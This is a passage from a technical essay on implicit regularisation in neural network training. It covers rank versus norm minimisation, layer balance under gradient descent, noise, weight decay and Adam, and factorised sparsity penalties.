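The sign of the determinant matters as much as the size of the start. Random weights with symmetric continuous distributions give a positive determinant with probability one half, and multiplying them by a small constant doesn't change the sign. The theorem doesn't cover negative determinants, and some of those starts have the opposite outcome. If the product starts at

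$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

symmetry keeps both diagonal entries at zero and gradient flow ends at $z=0$, the solution of smallest norm. Two tiny starts of the same size can thus lead to opposite ends of the table.

Razin and Cohen also treat the case where a small number replaces the observed zero, which makes the low-rank solution finite. If that number is 0.01, training that starts with a positive determinant must end with $W_{11}$ at 100 or more, although the nuclear norm is smallest, at 2, when $W_{11}=0.01$. The norm that training reaches is then finite, but at least 50 times the minimum.

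This example doesn't contradict the original nuclear-norm conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which covers only matrices without negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix needs $W_{11}\ge100$ to fit the altered data, so the smallest nuclear norm in that class is also near 100. Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix whose only known entries are 1 at (1, 3), 100 at (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. A rank-two matrix without negative eigenvalues fits these entries with a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow with vanishing initialisation instead converges to $vv^\top$ with $v=(1,100,1,100)$, which has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

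### What low rank explains and what it does not

Both counterexamples end at or near rank one, and Razin and Cohen propose that minimising rank describes the bias better than minimising a norm. They also report experiments on tensors (arrays with more than two indices) written as sums of outer products of trainable vectors. Gradient descent without a penalty tended to find tensors that need few such products, so the tendency towards low rank extends beyond matrices to some nonlinear networks.

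Rank accounts for the cases in which norms fail, but training doesn't always minimise rank. Consider a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix $X$ with two measurements, $3X_{11}+X_{33}=1$ and $3X_{22}+X_{33}=1$. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0,0,1)$ fits and has rank one. The measurement matrices are diagonal, so they commute, and by the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, gradient flow from a vanishing multiple of the identity ends at a matrix of smallest nuclear norm. This is $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$, which has rank two. Training therefore minimises the nuclear norm here but not the rank, the reverse of the 4-by-4 example.

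Gradient flow from a tiny initialisation follows the greedy algorithm of Li and colleagues, which is consistent with both outcomes. The algorithm is only a heuristic for finding low rank, because it does not check whether a different first direction would have needed fewer steps. In the 3-by-3 example, the first two diagonal entries grow first because the initial pull on them is 3, compared with 2 on the third.

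Rank minimisation can also leave several solutions tied. In the 4-by-4 problem, the rank-one matrix $vv^\top$ fits for every $v=(s,100s,1/s,100/s)$ with $s>0$. Balance determines which of these matrices training reaches. The observed entries depend only on products of one of the first two entries of $v$ with one of the last two, so gradient flow conserves $v_1^2+v_2^2-v_3^2-v_4^2$. As the initialisation shrinks to zero, this difference also tends to zero, so $s$ tends to 1.

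The rank account is also limited to networks that compute a matrix or tensor. It is uninformative for a linear network with one output, whose weight matrices multiply to a single row, which can't have a rank above one. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, which have no product matrix.

### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, looked for a function $R$ for the simplest nonlinear model, $\max(0,w\cdot x)$, trained from $w=0$. Their data consist of three inputs:

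$$(3,-1,0),\qquad(4,2,0),\qquad(0,c,c),$$

with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two targets require $w_1=5$ and $w_2=-1$. The third holds whenever $w_3\le0$, because the neuron then outputs zero on the third input. Every point $(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ therefore fits the data for every $c\ge0$, and the one with the smallest L2 norm is $(5,-1,0)$.

Gradient flow ends at $s=0$ only when $c=0$. For $c=1$ it ends with $s$ between $-0.045$ and $-0.035$, and for $c=5$ between $-0.22$ and $-0.20$. This happens because the first two examples initially push $w_2$ upwards, which makes the neuron wrongly output a positive number on the third input. Gradient flow corrects this partly by lowering $w_3$. Later $w_2$ falls, the neuron becomes inactive on the third input, and $w_3$ stops changing because its gradient is zero from then on.

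Suppose a function $R(w)$ describes the bias, so that gradient flow always ends at a minimiser of $R$ among the points that fit. With $c=0$ it ends at $(5,-1,0)$ when it could have ended at $(5,-1,s)$, and with $c=1$ the reverse happens, so $R$ must have the same value at both points. Rotating or scaling the data rotates or scales the whole path, so $R$ must also have the same value at any $w$ as at every point a small, fixed proportion of $\|w\|$ away in a perpendicular direction. Repeated moves of this kind connect points of the same length and lead outwards to points of any greater length. Vardi and Shamir use them to prove that $R$ is constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so it excludes nothing. The proof also works with more than three inputs.

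The result rules out an exact description but not an approximate one. Because the ReLU never decreases, moving along the gradient flow never takes $w$ further from any point that fits the data. Let $w^*$ be the point of smallest L2 norm that fits. If training starts from zero and converges to a point $w_\infty$ with zero loss, then

$$\|w_\infty-w^*\|\le\|w^*\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|w_\infty\|\le2\|w^*\|.$$

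In the example the discrepancy is much smaller, since $(5,-1,-0.22)$ is less than 0.1 per cent longer than $(5,-1,0)$. If $w^*$ is small, a bound within a factor of two is enough for standard guarantees about test error. For strictly increasing activations, such as the leaky ReLU, the L2 norm describes the bias exactly.

Vardi and Shamir also suggest letting $R$ depend on the data, but only in some simple way. Without this restriction the idea is trivial, because one could define $R$ to be 0 at the point training reaches and 1 everywhere else.

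### What remains is balance

Adding an outgoing weight to the neuron gives the smallest ReLU network with a hidden layer, $v\max(0,w\cdot x)$. Gradient flow conserves $\|w\|^2-v^2$, so if it starts at $w=0$ with $v>0$ tending to zero, it can reach only balanced points, where $v=\|w\|$. A function $R$ can encode this restriction, for instance by being 0 at balanced points and 1 elsewhere. Vardi and Shamir argue that $R$ can encode nothing more, because it must have the same value at all balanced points other than zero.

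The proof of this second result assumes that, for $c=5$, the third coordinate of $vw$ still has a negative limit as the starting value of $v$ goes to zero. Experiments using gradient descent with a step size of $10^{-5}$, from starting values between 1 and $10^{-5}$, supported this assumption. If the assumption holds, no function of the weights can describe the bias of general two-layer ReLU networks as a preference for small norm or sparsity, because such a function would also have to work for a network with one hidden neuron.

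The layers stay balanced regardless of the data, the loss or whether training converges, because the conservation law comes from the network's rescaling symmetry. Whether training minimises a norm depends on all three, and also on the scale and shape of the initialisation. In the example of the matrix with one missing entry, the layers stay balanced but every norm goes to infinity, and the proof that the norms diverge relies on that balance.

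This result is general, but balance does little to determine which function the network learns. Balanced weights can produce every function that the network can compute, including ones that require a far larger weight norm than others that fit the data. In the 2-by-2 example at depth 2, the squared norm of the weights equals twice the nuclear norm of the product throughout training, and both grow without limit.

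## What finite steps, noise, weight decay and Adam do to balance

Gradient flow exactly preserves the imbalance of the starting weights. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates gradients from batches, usually adds weight decay and often uses Adam. Each of these changes the imbalance, and we can calculate by how much for a single coefficient $x=uv$.

### Finite steps

Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$, and let $h$ be the step size. One step of gradient descent replaces $u$ by $u-hgv$ and $v$ by $v-hgu$. When we square both and subtract, the terms in $h$ cancel, as they do in the conservation proof, but the terms in $h^2$ remain:

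$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-h^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

The imbalance shrinks whenever $|hg|<\sqrt2$. Gradient flow follows a hyperbola in the plane of $u$ and $v$, while a finite step leaves the curve along its tangent, which lies on the side nearer to balance.

Small steps have only a slight effect on the imbalance. For the loss $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2$ and the start $(u,v)=(10, 0.1)$, one step of size 0.01 lowers the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ from 99.99 to 99.98. That step also brings the loss almost to zero, so the imbalance hardly changes afterwards. Each step of size $h$ changes the imbalance by an amount of order $h^2$, but the number of steps needed to cover a given stretch of gradient flow is proportional to $1/h$, so the total drift over that stretch is of order $h$. Marcotte and colleagues prove, under suitable assumptions, that the conservation laws of gradient flow hold approximately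 under stochastic gradient descent, with an error bound that scales as the square of the step size, and they illustrate the bound with experiments.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give the exact formula for linear networks. If $G_l$ is the gradient for layer $l$, one step changes the imbalance matrix $D_l$ by

$$h^2\,(G_{l+1}^\top G_{l+1}-G_lG_l^\top).$$

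This expression has no fixed sign, so finite steps can also increase the imbalance between two matrices. The same second-order terms appear in ReLU networks, where they can explain why the gap between the first two layers grew slightly in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, studied the simpler case of a product of single numbers, $W=w_1\cdots w_d$, trained towards the target 1. He defined layer imbalance as the largest difference between the squared weights of any two layers, and proved that it never increases if $W$ starts within $\tfrac12$ of the target and the step size adapts to the current weights. The imbalance need not reach zero, because the factor by which it shrinks at each step approaches 1 as the loss vanishes. A network that fits its data quickly therefore keeps most of its imbalance.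 Driving the imbalance to zero would require keeping the loss away from zero, for instance by raising the step size whenever the loss becomes small.

### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

Gradient descent with step size $h$ can settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is below $2/h$. For the loss $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2$, the sharpness at a zero-loss point is $u^2+v^2$. Gradient flow from $(u,v)=(10, 0.1)$ ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 100, so gradient descent can settle there only if its step size is below about 0.02.

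With a step size of 0.03, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 416 in six steps as $uv$ overshoots the target in alternating directions. Meanwhile $|hg|$ rises to 0.87, so the factor $1-h^2g^2$ falls to 0.25. Training then settles at a zero-loss point near (2.73, 0.73), where $u^2-v^2$ is about 6.9 instead of 99.99 and the sharpness is about 8.

In this example the large step improves balance, lowers the weight norm and flattens the minimum all at once, because only one product fits the data. When several products fit, the flattest solution may not have the smallest norm. An example is the equation $2x_1+x_2=2$ from the first section, with each coefficient a balanced product of two factors and half the squared error as the loss. The sharpness at a solution is then $2(4|x_1|+|x_2|)$. The solution (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm and a sharpness of 8, while (0, 2) has twice the L1 norm and a sharpness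 of 4. With a step size between 0.25 and 0.5, gradient descent can settle at (0, 2) but not at (1, 0).

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports such a conflict in ordinary networks. The basic experiment trained a fully connected ReLU network with 200 neurons per hidden layer by full-batch gradient descent on the first 5,000 images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. All runs started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss, and only the step size $h$ varied. The critical step size was about $2/s$, where $s$ is the largest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on its way to the same loss. Below it, the final sharpness and the L1 norm of the weights hardly changed with $h$. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as $2/h$ and the L1 norm rose approximately linearly. The L2 and nuclear norms also rose, and the same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet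 and a Vision Transformer.

Rebalancing the neurons without changing the function would have lowered the L2 norm. The norm rose instead, so these large steps must also have led to different functions, or at least to different sets of neurons.

Test error was lowest at intermediate step sizes for MNIST with the squared loss and, less clearly, for CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss, but not for CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. For a diagonal network with shared weights and one training example, the paper proves that neither the solution with the smallest L1 norm nor the flattest solution has the lowest expected error.

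### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks flat minima directly. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. One version, $\ell_\infty$-SAM, shifts each weight by $\rho$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study the continuous-time limit of SAM on diagonal linear networks for classification. For one training example, when $u$ and $v$ are positive and the loss falls as $uv$ grows, their equations become

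$$\dot u=|g|\,(v-\rho),\qquad \dot v=|g|\,(u-\rho).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $u-\rho$ and the second by $v-\rho$ shows that $(u-\rho)^2-(v-\rho)^2$ stays constant, instead of $u^2-v^2$. If training starts at $(u,v)=(3,2)$ with $\rho=1$, this constant is 3. The factors get closer as they grow, so $u^2-v^2$ falls from 5 towards 3. SAM therefore reduces the imbalance here but does not remove it. Factors that start equal also stay equal.

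Even with equal factors, SAM can reach a different classifier from gradient flow. Moon and colleagues prove that, with two equal factors per coefficient, SAM shrinks a coefficient to zero if its factors start below $\rho$ and grows it if they start above $\rho$. Suppose the training input is (2, 1), $\rho$ is 1, and the factors start at 0.5 for the first coefficient and 1.5 for the second. SAM ends up using only the second input coordinate, whereas gradient flow would use only the first.

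The more common version, $\ell_2$-SAM, shifts the weights along the gradient itself. At depth 2, if the loss goes to zero and the classifier's direction converges, $\ell_2$-SAM reaches the same L1 margin solution as gradient descent. During training, though, the classifier can rely on the weaker inputs first and the stronger ones later.

### Noise from batches

A batch of $b$ examples gives an estimate of $g$ with variance $s^2/b$, where $s^2$ is the variance across single examples. The average shrinking factor per step is then $1-h^2(g^2+s^2/b)$. At a minimum of the average loss, $g$ is zero, but the noise remains unless the model fits every example exactly. The imbalance therefore keeps shrinking after the average loss has stopped falling. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write this as

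$$\frac{d}{dt}\,|u^2-v^2|=-\frac{h}{b}\,s^2\,|u^2-v^2| .$$

Suppose the labels for $uv$ are 1 and 3 equally often. The best fit is still $uv=2$, but the derivative for a single example there is now $+1$ or $-1$, so $s^2=1$. With a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 1, the imbalance falls by at least a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps.

Batch noise has this effect because it changes only $g$, so it moves $(u,v)$ along the direction $(v,u)$, never directly along the curve of equal products. Gaussian noise added separately to $u$ and $v$ also pushes the weights along that curve, so $u^2-v^2$ wanders further and further. In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments on a scalar problem, gradient descent conserved $u^2-v^2$, gradient descent with injected noise made it diverge, and stochastic gradient descent made it decay to zero.

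Ginsburg's analysis and that of Ziyin and colleagues both show the imbalance shrinking under SGD with discrete steps, but their continuous-time results differ. Ginsburg finds that the imbalance stays constant under "continuous SGD", whereas Ziyin and colleagues find that it decays under a stochastic differential equation. The results differ because that equation keeps the second-order effect of finite steps, which Ginsburg's continuous limit drops.

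### The law of balance between layers

For weight vectors $u$ and $w$ with a rescaling symmetry, the result of Ziyin and colleagues, which they call the law of balance, is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(\|u\|^2-\|w\|^2\bigr)=\frac hb\,(N_u-N_w),$$

where $N_u$ and $N_w$ are the total variances of the single-example gradients for $u$ and for $w$. The weights with the noisier gradient grow relative to the others. Since the gradient for $u$ scales with the size of $w$, and vice versa, this process corrects itself and stops when the two noise levels are equal.

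Equal gradient noise does not generally mean equal norms. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $v$, its inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the errors at the minimum are independent of the inputs, with variance $s^2$. The gradient for $v$ then has variance $s^2\|w\|^2$, and the 100 gradients for $w$ have a total variance of $100\,s^2v^2$. These are equal when $\|w\|^2=100\,v^2$, so the incoming norm is ten times the outgoing one. The neuron's squared norm, $\|w\|^2+v^2$, is then about five times the smallest value that gives the same function.

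Ziyin and colleagues tested the law on a network with 20 inputs, 200 ReLU neurons and 20 outputs, trained to reproduce its input from noisy labels. The noise terms balanced exactly, and the norms of the two layers balanced approximately. The calculation above also predicts nearly equal norms when the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, so this experiment could not distinguish balanced noise from balanced norms. They suggest that the bias of stochastic gradient descent is equivalent to weight decay under a rescaling symmetry. That is accurate for a product of two numbers, but weight decay always pushes the norms towards equality, and noise does not always do so.

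Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to other symmetries, including the one that arises when two matrices enter the loss only through their product. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, each curve of equivalent weights generated by a single symmetry contains one point where the noise balances, and that this point, which may lie at infinity, attracts training. Where training ends along the curve therefore does not depend on the starting weights, whereas under gradient flow it does. In a matrix factorisation experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached solutions that agreed with the predicted equilibrium, while gradient descent from the same start ended an order of magnitude away.

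The theorem also covers full-batch gradient descent, because finite steps alone produce the drift. In the 2024 experiments, however, training reached the equilibrium much more easily with noise. The drift stops if the model fits every example exactly, since all the single-example gradients are then zero. The theory of implicit regularisation mostly studies this case, but Ziyin and his co-authors consider it irrelevant to large language models, whose training text far exceeds the size of the model.

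### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength $a$ adds $-au$ and $-av$ to the two equations of gradient flow. The terms in $g$ still cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2)=-2a\,(u^2-v^2),$$

so the imbalance falls as $e^{-2at}$, whatever the data. Marcotte and colleagues prove a general version. Each conserved quantity of plain gradient flow gives one for gradient flow with weight decay, obtained by evaluating the original at the weights multiplied by $e^{at}$. Here the new conserved quantity is $e^{2at}(u^2-v^2)$. The sums of weights that stay constant in a softmax layer are linear in the weights, so they fall as $e^{-at}$.

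With finite steps, each step multiplies the imbalance by $(1-ha)^2-h^2g^2$. For a step size of $h=0.1$ and a weight decay of $a=0.0005$, both common in image classification, the decay alone reduces the imbalance by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps.

Ginsburg describes two phases of training. In the first, the loss falls until the weights are close to the curve of minima. In the second, the weights slide along that curve towards its flat, balanced part. From (10, 0.1) with target 2 and $a=0.001$, the first phase takes a small fraction of one unit of time, while the second reduces the imbalance by a factor of $e$ every 500 units. Stopping training once the loss appears to stop falling would therefore leave the weights unbalanced, with a squared norm far above the minimum.

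Noise and weight decay have competing effects on balance. The equilibrium that Ziyin and colleagues derived in 2024 lies between equal norms and equal noise. Stronger decay moves it towards equal norms, and a larger ratio of step size to batch size moves it towards equal noise.

### Adam and sign descent

Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the first-order terms no longer cancel. If the steps for $u$ and $v$ are $h\alpha gv$ and $h\beta gu$, then $u^2-v^2$ changes by

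$$-2h\,g\,uv\,(\alpha-\beta)$$

plus terms of order $h^2$. Das and colleagues use this formula to show that Adam can change the imbalance much faster than gradient descent does. The change can go in either direction.

Under sign descent, the usual simplified model of Adam, $|u|$ and $|v|$ both change at the rate $-\operatorname{sign}(g\,uv)$, so $|u|-|v|$ stays constant. Jacobs and colleagues prove more generally that if each weight moves at a speed proportional to the absolute value of its gradient raised to the power $q-1$, then $|w_i|^q-|w_j|^q$ stays constant for any two factors $w_i$ and $w_j$ of a coefficient. Gradient flow has $q=2$ and sign descent has $q=1$.

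Under this new law, small starting weights do less to produce balance. In the earlier example, which starts at (0.02, 0.01) and ends at $uv=2$, gradient flow brings $u^2/v^2$ down to 1.00015. Sign descent ends with a ratio of 1.014, and $u^2-v^2$ grows from 0.0003 to about 0.028.

An experiment with the actual Adam algorithm matches this prediction. Das and colleagues minimised $(uv-1)^2$ from $(u,v)=(1,6)$, where the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ is −35. After 5,000 full-batch steps, Adam had moved the imbalance to about −27, where it stuck. If $|u|-|v|$ stays at −5, the endpoint with $uv=1$ is (0.193, 5.193), where the imbalance is −26.9. When the targets cycled through 0, 1 and 2 across batches, both Adam and stochastic gradient descent brought the imbalance close to zero.

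The law for $|u|-|v|$ does not carry over to matrices. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified Adam, without batches or running averages, which reduces to sign descent. In two-layer linear networks they found numerically that nothing stays constant, except when both layers are single numbers. (The calculation above adds one further case. With one input and one output, $|u_i|-|v_i|$ stays constant for each hidden unit, however many there are.)

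When each weight moves according to only the sign of its gradient, the smallest example without a conservation law is one neuron with an incoming weight $w=1$ and outgoing weights $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$ to two outputs. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to the products $a_1w$ and $a_2w$. The gradients for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $w$ are then $g_1$, $g_2$ and $2g_1+g_2$. When $g_1$ and $g_2$ have opposite signs, the sign of the gradient for $w$ depends on their relative sizes. Different data can therefore move $(a_1,a_2,w)$ along $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ or $(1,-1,-1)$. These directions span the whole space, so no nonconstant function of the three weights is conserved for all data. Gradient flow, by contrast, conserves $a_1^2+a_2^2-w^2$.

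### Escape from saddles

The two balance laws also lead to different speeds near a saddle point. Suppose a coefficient is the product of $L$ factors, one equal to zero and the others equal to a small number $\lambda$. Its derivative with respect to the zero factor is $\lambda^{L-1}$. Gradient flow moves that factor at speed $|g|\lambda^{L-1}$, so the coefficient starts to move at speed $|g|\lambda^{2(L-1)}$. Sign descent moves the factor at speed 1, so the coefficient starts to move at speed $\lambda^{L-1}$. With three factors and $\lambda=0.01$, the coefficient's speed is $10^{-8}|g|$ under gradient flow and $10^{-4}$ under sign descent.

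Jacobs and colleagues argue that this helps explain why Adam often does better than stochastic gradient descent in fine-tuning, where practitioners use small step sizes. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on two smaller data sets.

| Data set | SGD, small step size | SGD, larger tuned step size | Adam, small step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
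| Flowers | 1.2% | 62.1% | 80.5% |

The first column is weak evidence about saddles, because a small step size affects the two methods differently. Adam divides out the gradient's size, so it still moves each weight appreciably when the gradients are tiny. The tuned comparison is fairer, and there Adam's advantage ranges from large on Flowers to under two points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian at Adam's solution also had fewer negative eigenvalues, and they were smaller in magnitude, which is more direct evidence that Adam had moved further from a saddle.

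### Decoupled weight decay

Weight decay is not equivalent to a squared penalty under Adam. When the penalty is added to the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, which is called coupled weight decay. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly without adding a term to the gradient.

Under sign descent, decoupled decay of strength $a$ makes $|u|-|v|$ fall as $e^{-at}$, so it still balances the factors. It no longer favours sparsity as strongly, however. For balanced positive factors $u=v=\sqrt x$, the two methods give

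$$\text{gradient flow:}\quad \dot x=-2x\,(g+a),\qquad\text{sign descent:}\quad \dot x=-2\sqrt x\,\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(g)+a\sqrt x\bigr).$$

Under gradient flow, weight decay adds the constant $a$ to the derivative, as the L1 penalty $ax$ would. Under sign descent, it adds $a\sqrt x$, the slope of a penalty proportional to $x^{3/2}$. This slope is zero at $x = 0$, so the decay does not keep a weakly useful coefficient at exactly zero.

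With $L$ factors, Jacobs and colleagues obtain the exponent $1+1/L$ for sign descent, compared with $2/L$ for gradient flow. Sign descent with decoupled decay therefore approaches an L1 penalty only as the depth goes to infinity. The exponent describes how strongly the decay pulls on each coefficient, but it does not follow that training minimises the corresponding penalised loss, because the combined motion under sign descent is not a mirror flow. Coupled decay keeps the usual induced penalty with any optimiser because it changes the loss itself.

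Jacobs and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 whose weights they wrote as products of several factors. AdamW produced sparse weights only with very many factors and strong decay. Replacing Adam with AdamW can therefore remove the sparsity in training methods that rely on weight decay to create it.

### How long training remembers the initial scale

If gradient flow preserves the imbalance and practical training erodes it, the final network should depend on its starting weights under some training recipes and not under others. Das and colleagues tested a related dependence in ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied the overall scale of the random starting weights over 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. They trained the network at each scale with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for 6,250 networks in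 all. Every run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) without data augmentation, and the step size started at 0.001 and then decreased. AdamW and Muon had weak weight decay, and the other optimisers had none.

Their measure, initialisation memory, is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the starting scales. They evaluated each network at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. With a batch size of 128, the results were:

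| Optimiser | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |

Under stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although training accuracy was at least 99.5 per cent at every scale. The Adam runs used no weight decay, so decay cannot explain Adam's small gap. Momentum reduced the gap for stochastic gradient descent from 22.8 to 10.9 points at a batch size of 16, but barely reduced it at 128.

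The gap stayed at about 26 points when Das and colleagues continued stochastic gradient descent for 5,000 epochs with a constant step size, using a single seed. Larger steps reduced the gap. Das and colleagues propose measuring training time by the sum of $h^2/b$ over all steps, which is the order of the drift that batch noise causes in linear networks. The table gives this sum for runs without weight decay, ignoring the decrease in step size.

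| Batch size | Initial step size | Epochs | Sum of $h^2/b$ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap shrinks as the sum grows, with one small exception, even though the runs differ in batch size, step size and length. Several rows use a single seed, and the last run reached only about 91 per cent training accuracy.

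Weight decay worked faster. For weight decay, the quantity corresponding to the sum above is the decay strength times the sum of the step sizes. At a batch size of 128 and an initial step size of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.001 made this quantity 0.94 and left a gap of 17.4 points, while a decay strength of 0.005 made it 4.7 and left a gap of 0.9 points.

With a standard tuned recipe, accuracy no longer depended on the starting scale at a batch size of 128. The recipe used a step size of 0.1, momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005, data augmentation and 200 epochs, and accuracy was 94.2 per cent at both the smallest and the largest starting scale, the only two compared. At a batch size of 16, the same recipe was unstable for some seeds.

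These experiments measure how strongly the final weights depend on their initial scale, not how imbalanced they are. Scaling all the weights together changes both their size and their imbalance, and neither is the same as test accuracy. The networks also used batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network, so multiplying the incoming weights of a normalised layer by a positive constant does not change its output. Ziyin and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under this symmetry, gradient flow conserves the norm of those weights, while finite steps increase it. The measurements are consistent with this result, since the final norm followed the initial norm under stochastic gradient descent and moved towards a common range under Adam, AdamW and Muon.

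Part of the 26.5-point gap may come from a smaller effective step size rather than a preserved imbalance. Because of the same symmetry, multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by $c$ divides their gradient by $c$, so the relative change from one step shrinks by a factor of $c^2$. The largest starting scale is 25 times the smallest, which makes the effective step size for these layers 625 times smaller. Das and colleagues present their formulas as an organising principle for these results, and state that the linear model behind them does not determine test accuracy.

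## Training methods built on surrogate penalties

Weight decay on a pair of balanced factors acts as a sparsity or low-rank penalty on their product. Practitioners can therefore create such a penalty by adding factors that a network does not otherwise need. Other methods penalise the product directly, or rebalance the weights without adding a penalty.

### Why gradient descent handles an L1 penalty badly

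For a single weight $w$, the objective $\tfrac12(w-0.5)^2+|w|$ has its minimum at $w=0$, because there the loss pulls $w$ upwards with strength 0.5 and the penalty resists with strength 1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent sends a positive $w$ to $0.9w-0.05$ and a negative $w$ to $0.9w+0.15$. The penalty pushes equally hard however close $w$ is to zero, so $w$ overshoots and keeps moving between $-0.05$ and $0.15$. A smaller step size narrows this range, but $w$ still doesn't settle at zero. In a real network, the user has to pick a threshold and delete every weight whose magnitude is below it, and some of the deleted weights may be small but useful.

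We can instead write $w=uv$ and replace $|w|$ with $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$. If $u=v$, each step multiplies both factors by $1-0.1(0.5+u^2)$, which is at most 0.95. Starting from $w=1$, $w$ falls below $10^{-6}$ within 135 steps. It never reaches exactly zero either, but it shrinks steadily, so a tiny threshold is enough to identify it.

### From linear regression to any differentiable loss

Hoff (2017) used this factorisation to fit linear models with an L1 penalty. With $v$ fixed, finding $u$ is a least-squares problem with a squared penalty, which has an exact solution, so Hoff alternated between solving for $u$ and solving for $v$. Hoff also proved that the local minima of the factorised problem match those of the original problem, but only for linear models. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) extended this result to any differentiable loss, including that of a neural network, and replaced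 the alternating solutions with ordinary gradient-based training.

Gradient descent can get stuck at saddle points, and factorising a weight as $w=uv$ can create one at $u=v=0$. For the objective $\tfrac12(w-2)^2+|w|$, the best weight is 1, so training has to be able to leave $w=0$. Replacing $|w|$ with $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ gives a factorised objective that is approximately $2-2uv+\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ near zero, which equals $2-u^2$ when $u=v$. It curves downwards in that direction, so a small displacement along it grows exponentially. If training starts at exactly $u=v=0$, both gradients are zero and the weight never moves.

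Ziyin and Wang allow different penalties on the two factors, $\alpha u^2+\beta v^2$, which together induce the penalty $2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}\,|w|$. Every minimum satisfies $\sqrt\alpha\,|u|=\sqrt\beta\,|v|$, so their statement that $|u|=|v|$ at every minimum is true only when $\alpha=\beta$. Multiplying a group of weights by one extra trainable number and applying weight decay to both can remove the whole group at once.

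On an L1-penalised regression problem with a known exact solution, Ziyin and Wang found that the factorised method reached this solution at every level of sparsity. Gradient descent on the raw L1 penalty never reached a sparse solution, even with the best of four step sizes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each training step took less than 5 per cent longer with the factorised method.

Weight decay on a factorised model induces an L1 penalty whatever the scale of the starting weights. Training without a penalty also favours a small L1 norm implicitly, but only from very small starting weights. In a ReLU network, penalising one layer is not enough, because training can shrink that layer and enlarge the next without changing the function. Ziyin and Wang recommend a little weight decay on all the other layers to prevent divergence.

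*Smoothing the Edges*, by Kolb and colleagues, sets out a general framework that covers many penalties and ways of writing the weights as factors. The framework requires that the minimum of the smooth penalty, over all factors that produce a given weight, equal the original penalty on that weight. It also requires the map from factors to weights to be locally open, meaning that small changes to the factors can produce every sufficiently small change to the weight.

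Without the second condition, the rewriting can create false minima. Suppose we write $x=\xi^3-3\xi$ and minimise $(x+3)^2$. At $\xi=1$, $x$ is $-2$, and moving $\xi$ slightly in either direction raises $x$ and therefore the loss. Training can stop there, although lowering $x$ to $-3$ would reduce the loss to zero. Writing $x$ as the product $uv$ does not create false minima.

Kolb and colleagues also allow non-integer powers of the factors, which widens the choice of penalties. For example, if $x=u|v|^k$ with $k>0$, the smallest value of $u^2+v^2$ is proportional to $|x|^{2/(1+k)}$. Products of whole factors give only the exponents 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on.

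### More than two factors

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, write every weight and bias of a network as a product of $D$ numbers. If $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ are the vectors of factors and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, they minimise

$$L(\omega_1\odot\dots\odot\omega_D)+\frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\|\omega_d\|^2 .$$

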